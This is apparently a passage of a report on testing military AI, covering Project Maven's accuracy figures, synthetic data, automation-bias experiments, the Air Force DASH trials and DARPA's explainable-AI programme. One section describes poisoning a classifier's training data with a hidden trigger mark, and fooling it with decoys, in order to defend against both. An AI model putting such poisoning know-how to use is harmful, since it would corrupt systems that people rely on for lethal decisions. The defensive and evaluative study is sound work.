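Even with perfect labels, a single score can hide what an analyst most needs to know. In the earlier example of rare launchers, precision (the share of target labels that are correct) collapsed although recall (the share of targets found) stayed the same. The size of the fall depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other objects that the classifier wrongly labels as targets, and on the base rate, the share of all objects that really are targets. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate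 and b is the base rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

With 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, a classifier that examines 10,000 objects gives these results:

| Base rate | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

At a 30% base rate, an analyst can expect about nine in ten target labels to be right, but at 1%, more than eight in ten are wrong. Yet the classifier's accuracy, which the manual defines as the percentage of correct predictions, is similar in both cases, at 93.5% for the higher base rate and about 95% for the lower one. A program that never labelled anything as a target would be useless but 99% accurate at a 1% base rate.

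Developers can trade recall for precision by changing the score above which the classifier labels an object as a target. If a stricter threshold cuts recall from 90% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, precision at a 1% base rate rises from 15% to nearly 60%, but the classifier misses 30 of every 100 targets instead of 10. This may be a good tradeoff for a team choosing what to strike and a bad one for a team looking for launchers that are about to fire. To reach 90% precision without losing any recall, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

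The manual requires test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how further measures will fit the mission. A command can use these measures to predict how many false labels its analysts will have to reject, if it can estimate the base rate in its area.

### What Maven's scores measured

The distinction between precision and recall may explain why two accounts of Maven's first year conflict. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in the early work in Somalia.

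Both could be true. If the algorithm found 80 of the 100 real objects in a video but also drew 100 boxes around nothing of interest, its recall would be 80% and 56% of its boxes would be wrong. This may not be the explanation, because the figures may describe different algorithms or places, and Trajectory did not define "accuracy".

Either figure would also have missed the flickering labels that annoyed the operators. Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so an object's label disappeared in any frame where the algorithm missed it. The algorithms also marked everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. An algorithm that finds a truck in 80% of frames might get a respectable score, but the box around the truck will vanish several times a second. For video, a better test would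 measure how long the algorithm keeps track of each object.

The most widely quoted scores come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and about 30% in snow. Military Times attributed the same figures to Pentagon data, but applied them to "objects" in general and gave the lowest score for any bad weather or poor visibility. The narrower version seems safer, because a score for tanks does not establish one for trucks or radars.

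The 24-point gap between people and software is large, but neither article gives the number of pictures or the rate of false alarms. The gap could plausibly be due to chance if each side had labelled only 20 pictures, but this would be very unlikely with 200 each. Members of the Maven team told Manson that such comparisons were unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than people can and then pass its finds to a person to check. This is a reasonable defence of a system with modest recall, but a much weaker one if precision is low, because every false label takes time to check.

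Manson's 2026 interviews provide more figures, though for older failures. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower when the team took them to the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, and they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike.

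More recent official statements have mostly not reported accuracy. The NGA's director said that analysts had sorted 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision (Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*), which measures volume rather than accuracy. The agency also began a pilot for accrediting models and has since accredited two, one from its Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation assesses "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). This is useful evidence about how the developers worked, but it does not give outsiders an error rate.

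The Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). In November, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argued that there was no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. The current models are probably better than those of 2022 or 2024, since their developers have had several more years of data and training, but the public figures cannot show how much better.

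### Why combat data are scarce and soon dated

Collecting more pictures of the right kind would solve many of these problems. Developers of self-driving cars do this, but it is much harder for armed forces. Defense One pointed out that pedestrians and streetlights are easier to photograph from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Militaries may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints, because nobody had a use for those other views on the battlefield.

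A military may also own pictures that it cannot readily use. The Maven team had access to several years of drone video, but it was old, stored in cupboards and incompatible with current systems. The team had to persuade different parts of the military to let it collect new footage, including some from helicopters. Secrecy is another barrier, because a company that trains a model on unclassified pictures may never see the classified ones on which the model must eventually work. Maven's first demonstration, according to Kraus, used a model that a startup had trained on unclassified drone video for $120,000.

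Data from a past war may also show the wrong enemy. Maven's early pictures came from the Middle East because American drones were already flying there, although the officials behind the project were thinking about China. Even during one war, the enemy may change its vehicles or hide them better. Old pictures are a separate problem from old intelligence records at a command, which became an issue after the strike on a school in Minab.

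### Synthetic pictures

Researchers increasingly fill gaps in their data with synthetic data, which Defense One describes as pictures or video generated artificially from real data. With a good digital model of a launcher, developers can place it in snow or forest and view it from any angle. The labels are exact and take almost no work to produce, because the software records where it placed the launcher.

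A classifier trained on synthetic images may learn features specific to the simulator. Synthetic images may have cleaner edges, simpler shadows or less sensor noise than real ones, and these differences can affect a classifier even when people do not notice them. Synthetic overhead views might have helped the Air Force program's classifier handle the change of angle, but they would not have helped with the second sensor unless the simulator accurately reproduced that sensor's images.

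Testers can measure this transfer directly by training one version of the classifier on real pictures, one on synthetic pictures and one on both, then running all three on the same withheld real pictures. The synthetic data are worth using if the combined version clearly beats the version trained only on real pictures. A high score on more synthetic pictures can't replace this test. If a classifier scored 95% on simulated launchers and 60% on real ones, it would have reached 95% mainly by learning features of the simulator.

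The independent test set in the manual's scheme may also contain synthetic data. If the contractor and the testers use the same simulator, their pictures can share the same flaws even if no picture appears in both sets. The hardest case is a new enemy weapon that nobody has photographed well. Testers then have to use a similar object for which they have both real and synthetic pictures, check whether results from the synthetic pictures hold for the real ones, and argue that the same is true of the new weapon.

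### Pictures from the battlefield

The other remedy is to collect real pictures and retrain, and the best documented case is Maven's use in Ukraine. After the early failures in 2022, the Americans gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and pressed the companies that supplied the algorithms for better versions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes attempts to retrain the algorithms overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, "started to come back up", but this took time.

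This is good evidence that new pictures can repair a model, but Manson did not give the later scores or say whether anyone measured them on held-out data. A long column of tanks on a road is also an unusually easy target, and a model that learns from it may still miss a single tank under netting. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, though this is a manufacturer's estimate and not the result of a published test. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

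Ukraine's sharing of annotated combat footage in 2025 and 2026 gives other armies pictures that they could not collect in peacetime. The footage should be most useful to armies that expect to face Russian equipment in similar terrain, with similar drones. To measure this, an army could train its classifier with and without the Ukrainian pictures and compare the two on held-out pictures from its own sensors. It would need to repeat the test as Russian practice changed, and it would still have little evidence about a war at sea.

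The American effort to recognise Chinese ships shows that a lot of data may not be enough. The Maven team began collecting pictures of Chinese vessels in 2023 and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the demonstration did not establish how often it would work. Manson reports that accuracy is still disappointing. On a small boat with a single camera, spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose the ship it is tracking. Some drone makers preferred their own software, which Manson understands was trained on much less data.

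### Poisoned data and deceived sensors

An enemy who knows that an army relies on pictures can poison the data, which means manipulating what developers or testers use for training, validation or testing. Suppose someone slips pictures into the training set in which every launcher with a certain painted mark is labelled "truck". The classifier may learn to classify launchers with that mark as trucks and otherwise work normally. If none of the 3,000 pictures in the independent test set shows the mark, the classifier will score as well as a clean one.

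Testers need to check the data as well as the test score. Provenance records show who supplied each batch and who could have altered it. Testers can also use differential testing, which compares similar programs and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. For example, they might train two classifiers on pictures from different suppliers and examine every vehicle on which the classifiers disagree. This will fail if both suppliers bought the same corrupted pictures.

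Poisoning is harder to prevent in battlefield data because the enemy controls much of what the drones see. If annotators label convincing decoys as real launchers, the next version of the model will learn to identify decoys as launchers, even though nobody hacked a computer. The manual requires test plans to account for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning", which is broad enough to include mislabeled decoys.

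Physical deception requires no access to the training data. The manual calls attempts to fool a working model "evasion", and camouflage and decoys are the oldest forms of it. Camouflage lowers recall, and decoys lower precision. If a force with 100 launchers adds 100 decoys, and the classifier labels 90% of each as launchers, half of those labels will be wrong even if it never mistakes a truck for a launcher. Testing without decoys would not reveal this loss of precision.

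The manual requires live-fire testing to include poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. A useful result would include the method of deception and the scores with and without it, such as recall on the same vehicles before and after their crews covered them with netting. The crews should be free to improve their methods after seeing what the classifier found, as an enemy would be.

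## Experiments with operators in the loop

A dataset test measures the performance of the classifier alone. In the headquarters, an analyst accepts some of its labels and rejects others, so the list sent to the people who choose targets also depends on her judgment. To measure the quality of that list, testers must have analysts use the software and count the mistakes that remain.

### Three conditions and some planted errors

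In the basic experiment, analysts label a set of pictures alone, the classifier labels the same pictures alone, and analysts label them with the classifier's help. No analyst should see the same picture twice, because she might remember it. Testers can split the pictures into two sets of similar difficulty and give half the analysts the classifier for the first set and the other half for the second. Without this precaution, practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the classifier.

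*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a human-AI pair that beats the human alone and "human-AI synergy" for a pair that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. If law or policy requires a person to decide, a command cannot use the AI alone, so augmentation is the more practical measure. But a command that presents its analysts as a safeguard against the classifier's mistakes should also be able to show that the pair does better than the classifier alone.

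Testers also need to know how analysts respond when the classifier is wrong, but a good classifier makes few errors to observe. If it is right 85% of the time, an analyst who labels 60 pictures will see only about nine errors. Twenty analysts will see about 180, which is enough to estimate how often analysts accept wrong labels to within about seven percentage points, if their responses are independent. They probably are not, since some analysts will accept nearly every wrong label and others very few. In the extreme case, where each analyst accepts either all the wrong labels or none, the 180 responses would be only as informative as 20 independent ones, and the margin would be about 22 points.

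Testers can therefore plant errors in the classifier's labels. They decide in advance which pictures will be mislabelled, and vary this between analysts so that some see a given picture with the correct label and others see it with a wrong one. This separates the effect of the label from the difficulty of the picture. Making half the labels wrong would produce results quickly, but analysts might notice and stop trusting the classifier. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A test with too many planted errors may therefore make analysts look more careful than they will be in service. Testers should keep the error rate close to the real one and run more trials.

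Experiments also need to reproduce the analyst's working conditions. If she normally has ten seconds per picture, a test with unlimited time will probably overstate how many errors she catches. Some pictures should contain a launcher that the classifier has missed. Otherwise the experiment can measure only errors of commission, in which she follows a wrong label, and not errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software raised no alert.

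The most important measures are how often analysts accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Workload matters too, because an analyst who copes for an hour may not cope for a whole shift. Testers can ask her to rate her effort, record her heart rate, or give her a second task and measure how much her performance on it drops. Questionnaires about trust are the easiest data to collect, but they are a poor substitute for observing what analysts do.

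### What the pair scores

In a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher, the pair gets the right answer when the operator accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. If the AI is right with probability a, and the operator accepts a share c of its correct advice and a share w of its wrong advice, then

pair's score = ac + (1 − a)(1 − w)

With an AI that is right 85% of the time, three groups of operators would get these results:

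| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 85.25% |
| 95% | 40% | 89.75% |
| 80% | 40% | 77% |

The first group barely improves on the AI. In every 100 cases, these operators correct 4.5 of its 15 mistakes but spoil 4.25 of its 85 correct answers. The second group corrects nine mistakes and spoils no more correct answers than the first. The third group also corrects nine mistakes, but it rejects a fifth of the AI's correct advice and so spoils 17 correct answers. That leaves 77 correct answers, so these operators would do better without the AI if they could score 80% on their own. A general warning to be sceptical of the AI could easily make the second group behave like the third.

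The operator and AI together outperform the AI alone only if the operator's chance of rejecting wrong advice, divided by her chance of rejecting correct advice, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. She must be about 5.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice if the AI is 85% accurate, and 19 times as likely if it is 95% accurate. The second group would score 93.25% with the more accurate AI, which is higher than before but lower than the AI's own 95%. As the AI becomes more accurate, an operator who is equally careful has a harder time improving on it.

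This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Missing a launcher and striking a civilian truck are very different mistakes, so a real test should report them separately. The calculation also assumes that an analyst who rejects a wrong answer will then give the right one. When there are many possible answers, an analyst may know that a vehicle is not a tank and still misidentify it.

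### What the American manual asks of the team

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI requires programmes' test plans to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope". They must also check whether users react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission, and whether the instructions are good enough.

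These criteria are sensible, and testers could turn them into experiments fairly directly. To measure how well the analyst predicts the classifier's performance, they could show her a picture, ask whether the classifier will label it correctly, and then reveal the label. To measure whether she notices that the classifier has left its envelope, they could switch from clear daylight pictures to hazy ones partway through a session and count the wrong labels she accepts before she changes her behaviour.

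But the Department of Defense set no pass mark for these criteria and did not require a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The list of team criteria also uses "workload" oddly, to mean how much work the system can handle rather than how hard the operator has to work. The manual covers the operator's effort in a separate passage, which calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", but a programme could satisfy much of the list with questionnaires and response times.

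### Following random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on how often people accept wrong advice, with worrying results. Participants did a task framed as a simulation of drone warfare. They saw eight greyscale pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the symbol it had carried, and a robot gave its opinion. They could then keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

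The robot's advice was random and agreed with the participant half the time, whatever the correct answer was. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Each person did 12 trials and received no feedback on their accuracy.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in person | 423, online |
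| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The falls of 18 and 24 points apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed. Participants almost never changed an answer when it agreed, so the loss across all trials was probably about half as large, which is still a lot to lose from advice that contained no information.

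The robot's appearance made little difference. A humanlike robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. In the second experiment, participants changed 65.1% of their identifications when the machine displayed its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the humanlike version. The participants' own uncertainty seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their initial answer had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

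Changing an answer could be reasonable. Suppose a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an independent adviser who is right 85% of the time. The adviser will be right in about 69% of these disagreements, so the person should usually accept the adviser's answer. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent without evidence. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at this task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. An analyst who receives a new classifier without its test results is in a somewhat similar position.

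Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make participants feel that the decision was grave, and they state that it does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. The result is good evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine whose reliability they do not know, though it is poor evidence of how often a trained analyst would defer when she can study the picture.

### Identifying aircraft, from the public to West Point

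*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) used a task closer to a military one and a much larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and respondents could change their answer.

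Horowitz and Kahn scored respondents on a single index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

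The curve is plausible but less informative than it may seem, because some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always an error. The statistical model also explained very little of the variation in who switched. The results for respondents who had done badly in practice are more useful. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected an error rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that those with more AI background judged the advice better, and didn't merely use it less.

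In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful respondent could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

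This is the study most relevant to military use, but it does not establish that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. They also switched about half as often as the civilians when the advice came from a human analyst. People who rarely change their minds will follow little advice, whether it is good or bad. A fair test would compare how often each group switched from a wrong initial answer to a correct recommendation.

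The study's measure of "algorithm aversion" cannot settle this. The rate was about 45% in both groups, but it seems to overstate people's reluctance to accept correct advice. The study counted a respondent as averse if the advice was correct and she did not switch her answer. Its totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

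The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of justified confidence, which seems too generous because the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct. The result does show that a claim about testing can change how much future officers rely on a system, so it is important that such claims are true.

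The study also illustrates why questionnaires are a weak measure. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale of general trust in AI, yet the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in a military ethical dilemma, participants frequently questioned the robot's moral understanding and none described following it blindly, but Holbrook's participants might well have said the same.

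### When a person makes the AI worse

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

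| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat the human alone | −0.54 |
| The same, when the human alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two experiments with the same design help to explain why. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the pair scored 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the pair scored 90%. The AI misclassified 27 of every 100 birds, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

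This is a reason to measure analysts' unaided skill before relying on them to check a military classifier. People identify tanks well in clear weather, so analysts may be an effective check there, but they may be a poor one on blurred radar images, where the command most needs help. The average loss was also slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, at −0.27. Tasks where people created something showed a gain of 0.19, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Drafting a plan may therefore suit a human-AI pair better than labelling a vehicle.

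The experiments varied enormously, so the average of −0.23 does not predict how any particular system will perform. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. One version of the analyst's job worth testing would have the classifier handle the easy pictures alone while she spends her time on the rest.

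### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 with serving air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during an operation. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first two experiments, software teams had only a week or two to build tools. By the third, the tools were generating courses of action, which are outline plans for achieving a commander's aim.

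In the first, held in April, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Decision time fell to about a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as the humans', according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The battle managers used the software second, so some of the gain could have come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold speedup.

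In the second experiment, software matched weapons to targets. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people, as Henley reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that the AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his assessment with the enthusiastic official press release.

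When algorithms generate many plans, checking them becomes the bottleneck. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. One algorithm in the experiment had a validity rate of 70%, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be unusable. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check them all. The most useful measure would be how often battle managers noticed a subtly invalid plan before choosing it, but the official account does not report this. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teaming, but Henley gives no figures for workload.

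In the third experiment, held in September, American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of these were valid. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems that went well beyond air operations, and put the operators under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data.

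The winning tool was better prepared. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but its developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and picking the winner after the event tends to overstate how good it is. The organisers simulated the weather by hand, although weather had caused some of the subtle errors in the second experiment.

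Henley does not give the number of plans the judges scored. If the operators produced only 25, the 48% would have a margin of error of about 20 points, which is far too small to explain the gap. The best tool very probably did outperform these operators on these problems. But the experiment compared people alone with software alone, so it is little help in judging how well they work together. The evidence that trust improved comes from participants such as First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who said that seeing "about 80% solutions" had increased her trust. That is encouraging, but her trust would be calibrated only if she could tell which 20% to fix.

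According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reported that the Air Force planned three more DASH events in 2026, beginning in May. These will be more informative if the Air Force publishes the number of operators, the pair's score and the share of planted errors the operators caught.

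### Civilians, stakes and short sessions

Most of this evidence comes from civilians who had nothing at stake and used the AI for a few minutes, so it may not apply to military operators. Military training might make people more careful, as the West Point result suggests, or more willing to follow a system that the chain of command has approved. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, which gives some support for using non-experts, but the people they mention are doctors, students and online workers rather than targeting staff.

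Real stakes do not reliably fix the problem either. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and established practice favoured the automated settings. The opposite error occurred in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Trained crews in real operations have therefore sometimes relied on automation too much and sometimes too little, and it is not obvious which error a given headquarters should fear more.

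The short sessions are probably the most serious limitation. Ten or twelve trials without feedback cannot show whether an analyst who has seen thousands of correct labels would stop checking or learn exactly where the classifier tends to fail.

The reply to all three objections is that only an experiment can control the error rate. Nobody can deliberately mislabel a civilian truck during a war to see whether the analyst notices. Often nobody learns afterwards what a vehicle was, so nobody can work out how much wrong advice the analyst accepted. This is a good argument for running experiments, but it does not make a percentage from an online survey apply to a targeting cell. A command that wants to know how often its own analysts accept wrong advice should plant errors in their training sessions over several weeks, using the version of the classifier they will take to war.

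### Training and changes to the display

Training is the obvious remedy for over-reliance, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they say they cannot prove it. They did not assign the training at random. The cadets had also scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, and took the survey three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. A statistical model can adjust for practice scores, but not for every other difference between civilians and people admitted to a military academy.

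Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little training could backfire. If background knowledge causes the change in switching, an afternoon's introduction to AI might move an operator from mild scepticism to the peak of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone, so this is a hypothesis to test. Simple warnings do not look promising, since Holbrook's robot told participants it was fallible and they still followed it in most disagreements.

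Changes to the interface have slightly better support, though the evidence comes from outside the military. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. These features make users think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait or ask for it. Displaying the AI's confidence seems less useful. In Vaccaro's analysis, neither confidence displays nor explanations made a significant difference to the joint performance of the human and AI.

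Participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, but this did not eliminate overreliance. An analyst whose screen shows the classifier's box from the start lacks that protection, so these experiments may understate how much she would rely on the classifier. Making her answer first would also slow her down, and speed is the main benefit the Air Force claims for its tools.

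To test a course properly, a command could randomly assign half its analysts to practise with planted errors and immediate feedback, while the rest take the standard course. It would then test both groups on new pictures at a realistic error rate, and again several months later. It would need to report how often analysts accepted wrong advice and how often they accepted correct advice. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, a course that cut acceptance of wrong advice from 70% to 40% would raise the joint accuracy of analyst and AI by 4.5 percentage points. That gain would disappear if the course also cut acceptance of correct advice from 95% to just under 90%.

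## Experiments on explanations of the system's reasoning

To improve on the classifier, an analyst has to reject its wrong labels much more often than its correct ones. Explanations are supposed to help her tell the two apart by showing why the classifier chose each label.

Suppose the classifier marks a vehicle at the edge of a wood as a launcher, with a score of 0.87. Testers want to know why, because the model may have learned the wrong cue, such as tyre tracks. They have days, thousands of pictures and access to the model, so they can use an explanation that takes work to interpret. The analyst, who has perhaps ten seconds to accept or reject the label, may find the same explanation useless. An investigator examining a mistaken strike has weeks, but must reconstruct what the software processed and what people saw at the time.

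### Six kinds of explanation

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of a picture by how much it influenced the label. One way to make one is to cover one small patch at a time, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. If covering the back of the vehicle cuts the score from 0.87 to 0.30, and covering the road cuts it only to 0.85, the back appears red and the road blue. The map shows where the evidence was, but not how the classifier interpreted it. A red patch over a long tube looks the same whether the tube is a missile canister or a drainpipe.

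Software can also show the training pictures that the classifier treats as most similar to a new one. The classifier turns every picture into a list of numbers before it assigns a label, and the software finds the training pictures whose lists are closest to the new picture's list. If several of them show crane trucks that someone labelled as launchers, a tester has probably found the cause of the classifier's mistake.

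A counterfactual is a change to the picture that would have changed the label. For example, the software might remove the tube from the vehicle's roof, changing the label to "truck". Counterfactuals are closer to how people explain things, but many edits may change the label, and some produce pictures that no camera would take.

A confidence score does not explain the system's output, but it may be the only guide the operator has on the screen. It is useful only if it is well calibrated, and the scores of the Air Force's experimental program were not.

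Links to source records show the evidence behind a conclusion rather than how the classifier works. If a targeting platform reports a launcher unit in the wood, a link might open the intercepted message or site record behind the report. The analyst can then read the record and check its age, which became an issue at Minab.

Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning, for example that the vehicle has eight wheels and a raised canister and is close to a known launch site. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the label.

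### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, planned a programme on explanations in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. David Gunning and David Aha, who worked on the programme, described its design and early progress in a 2019 paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They explain that 11 teams built systems, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The intended users were an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's finds to report and an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

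The teams tried three approaches. Some changed deep neural networks so that their internal features matched things people can name. Raytheon BBN's system, for example, could give two wheels and handlebars as its reasons for labeling an object a bicycle. Others used models with a more readable structure, though Gunning and Aha note that the most explainable methods are often the least accurate. The third approach was to experiment on an existing model from the outside and infer a simpler model that imitates it. For the vehicle classifier, this might produce a short list of rules about shape and length, which would be useful only where they matched the classifier's output.

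Gunning and Aha argued that developers cannot measure the value of an explanation without experiments on people. They planned four conditions:

| Condition | What users received |
|---|---|
| Without explanation | The new system's answers only |
| With explanation | An explanation of every answer |
| Partial explanation | Explanations with some features removed |
| Control | Answers from a leading system that could not explain itself |

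The control condition is needed to show whether a team made its model less accurate in order to make it explainable. The first two conditions can't show this because both use the same model. The researchers measured whether users liked the explanations, understood the system, performed the task better and knew when to trust it. Many of the early test problems came from computer games, driving simulators, cooking videos and questions about pictures, which were practical for research teams but very different from the work of a targeting cell.

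The results were mixed. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, a group with links to one of the DARPA teams, asked people to predict whether a system would answer questions about pictures correctly. Explanations made these predictions more accurate, especially when the system was wrong. Another team compared four configurations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. People found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning when the team gave them a structured after-action review, a step-by-step way to assess the AI. This suggests that testers and investigators may need a good procedure as much as a good display.

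The programme's own retrospective, which Gunning and three colleagues published in 2021, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

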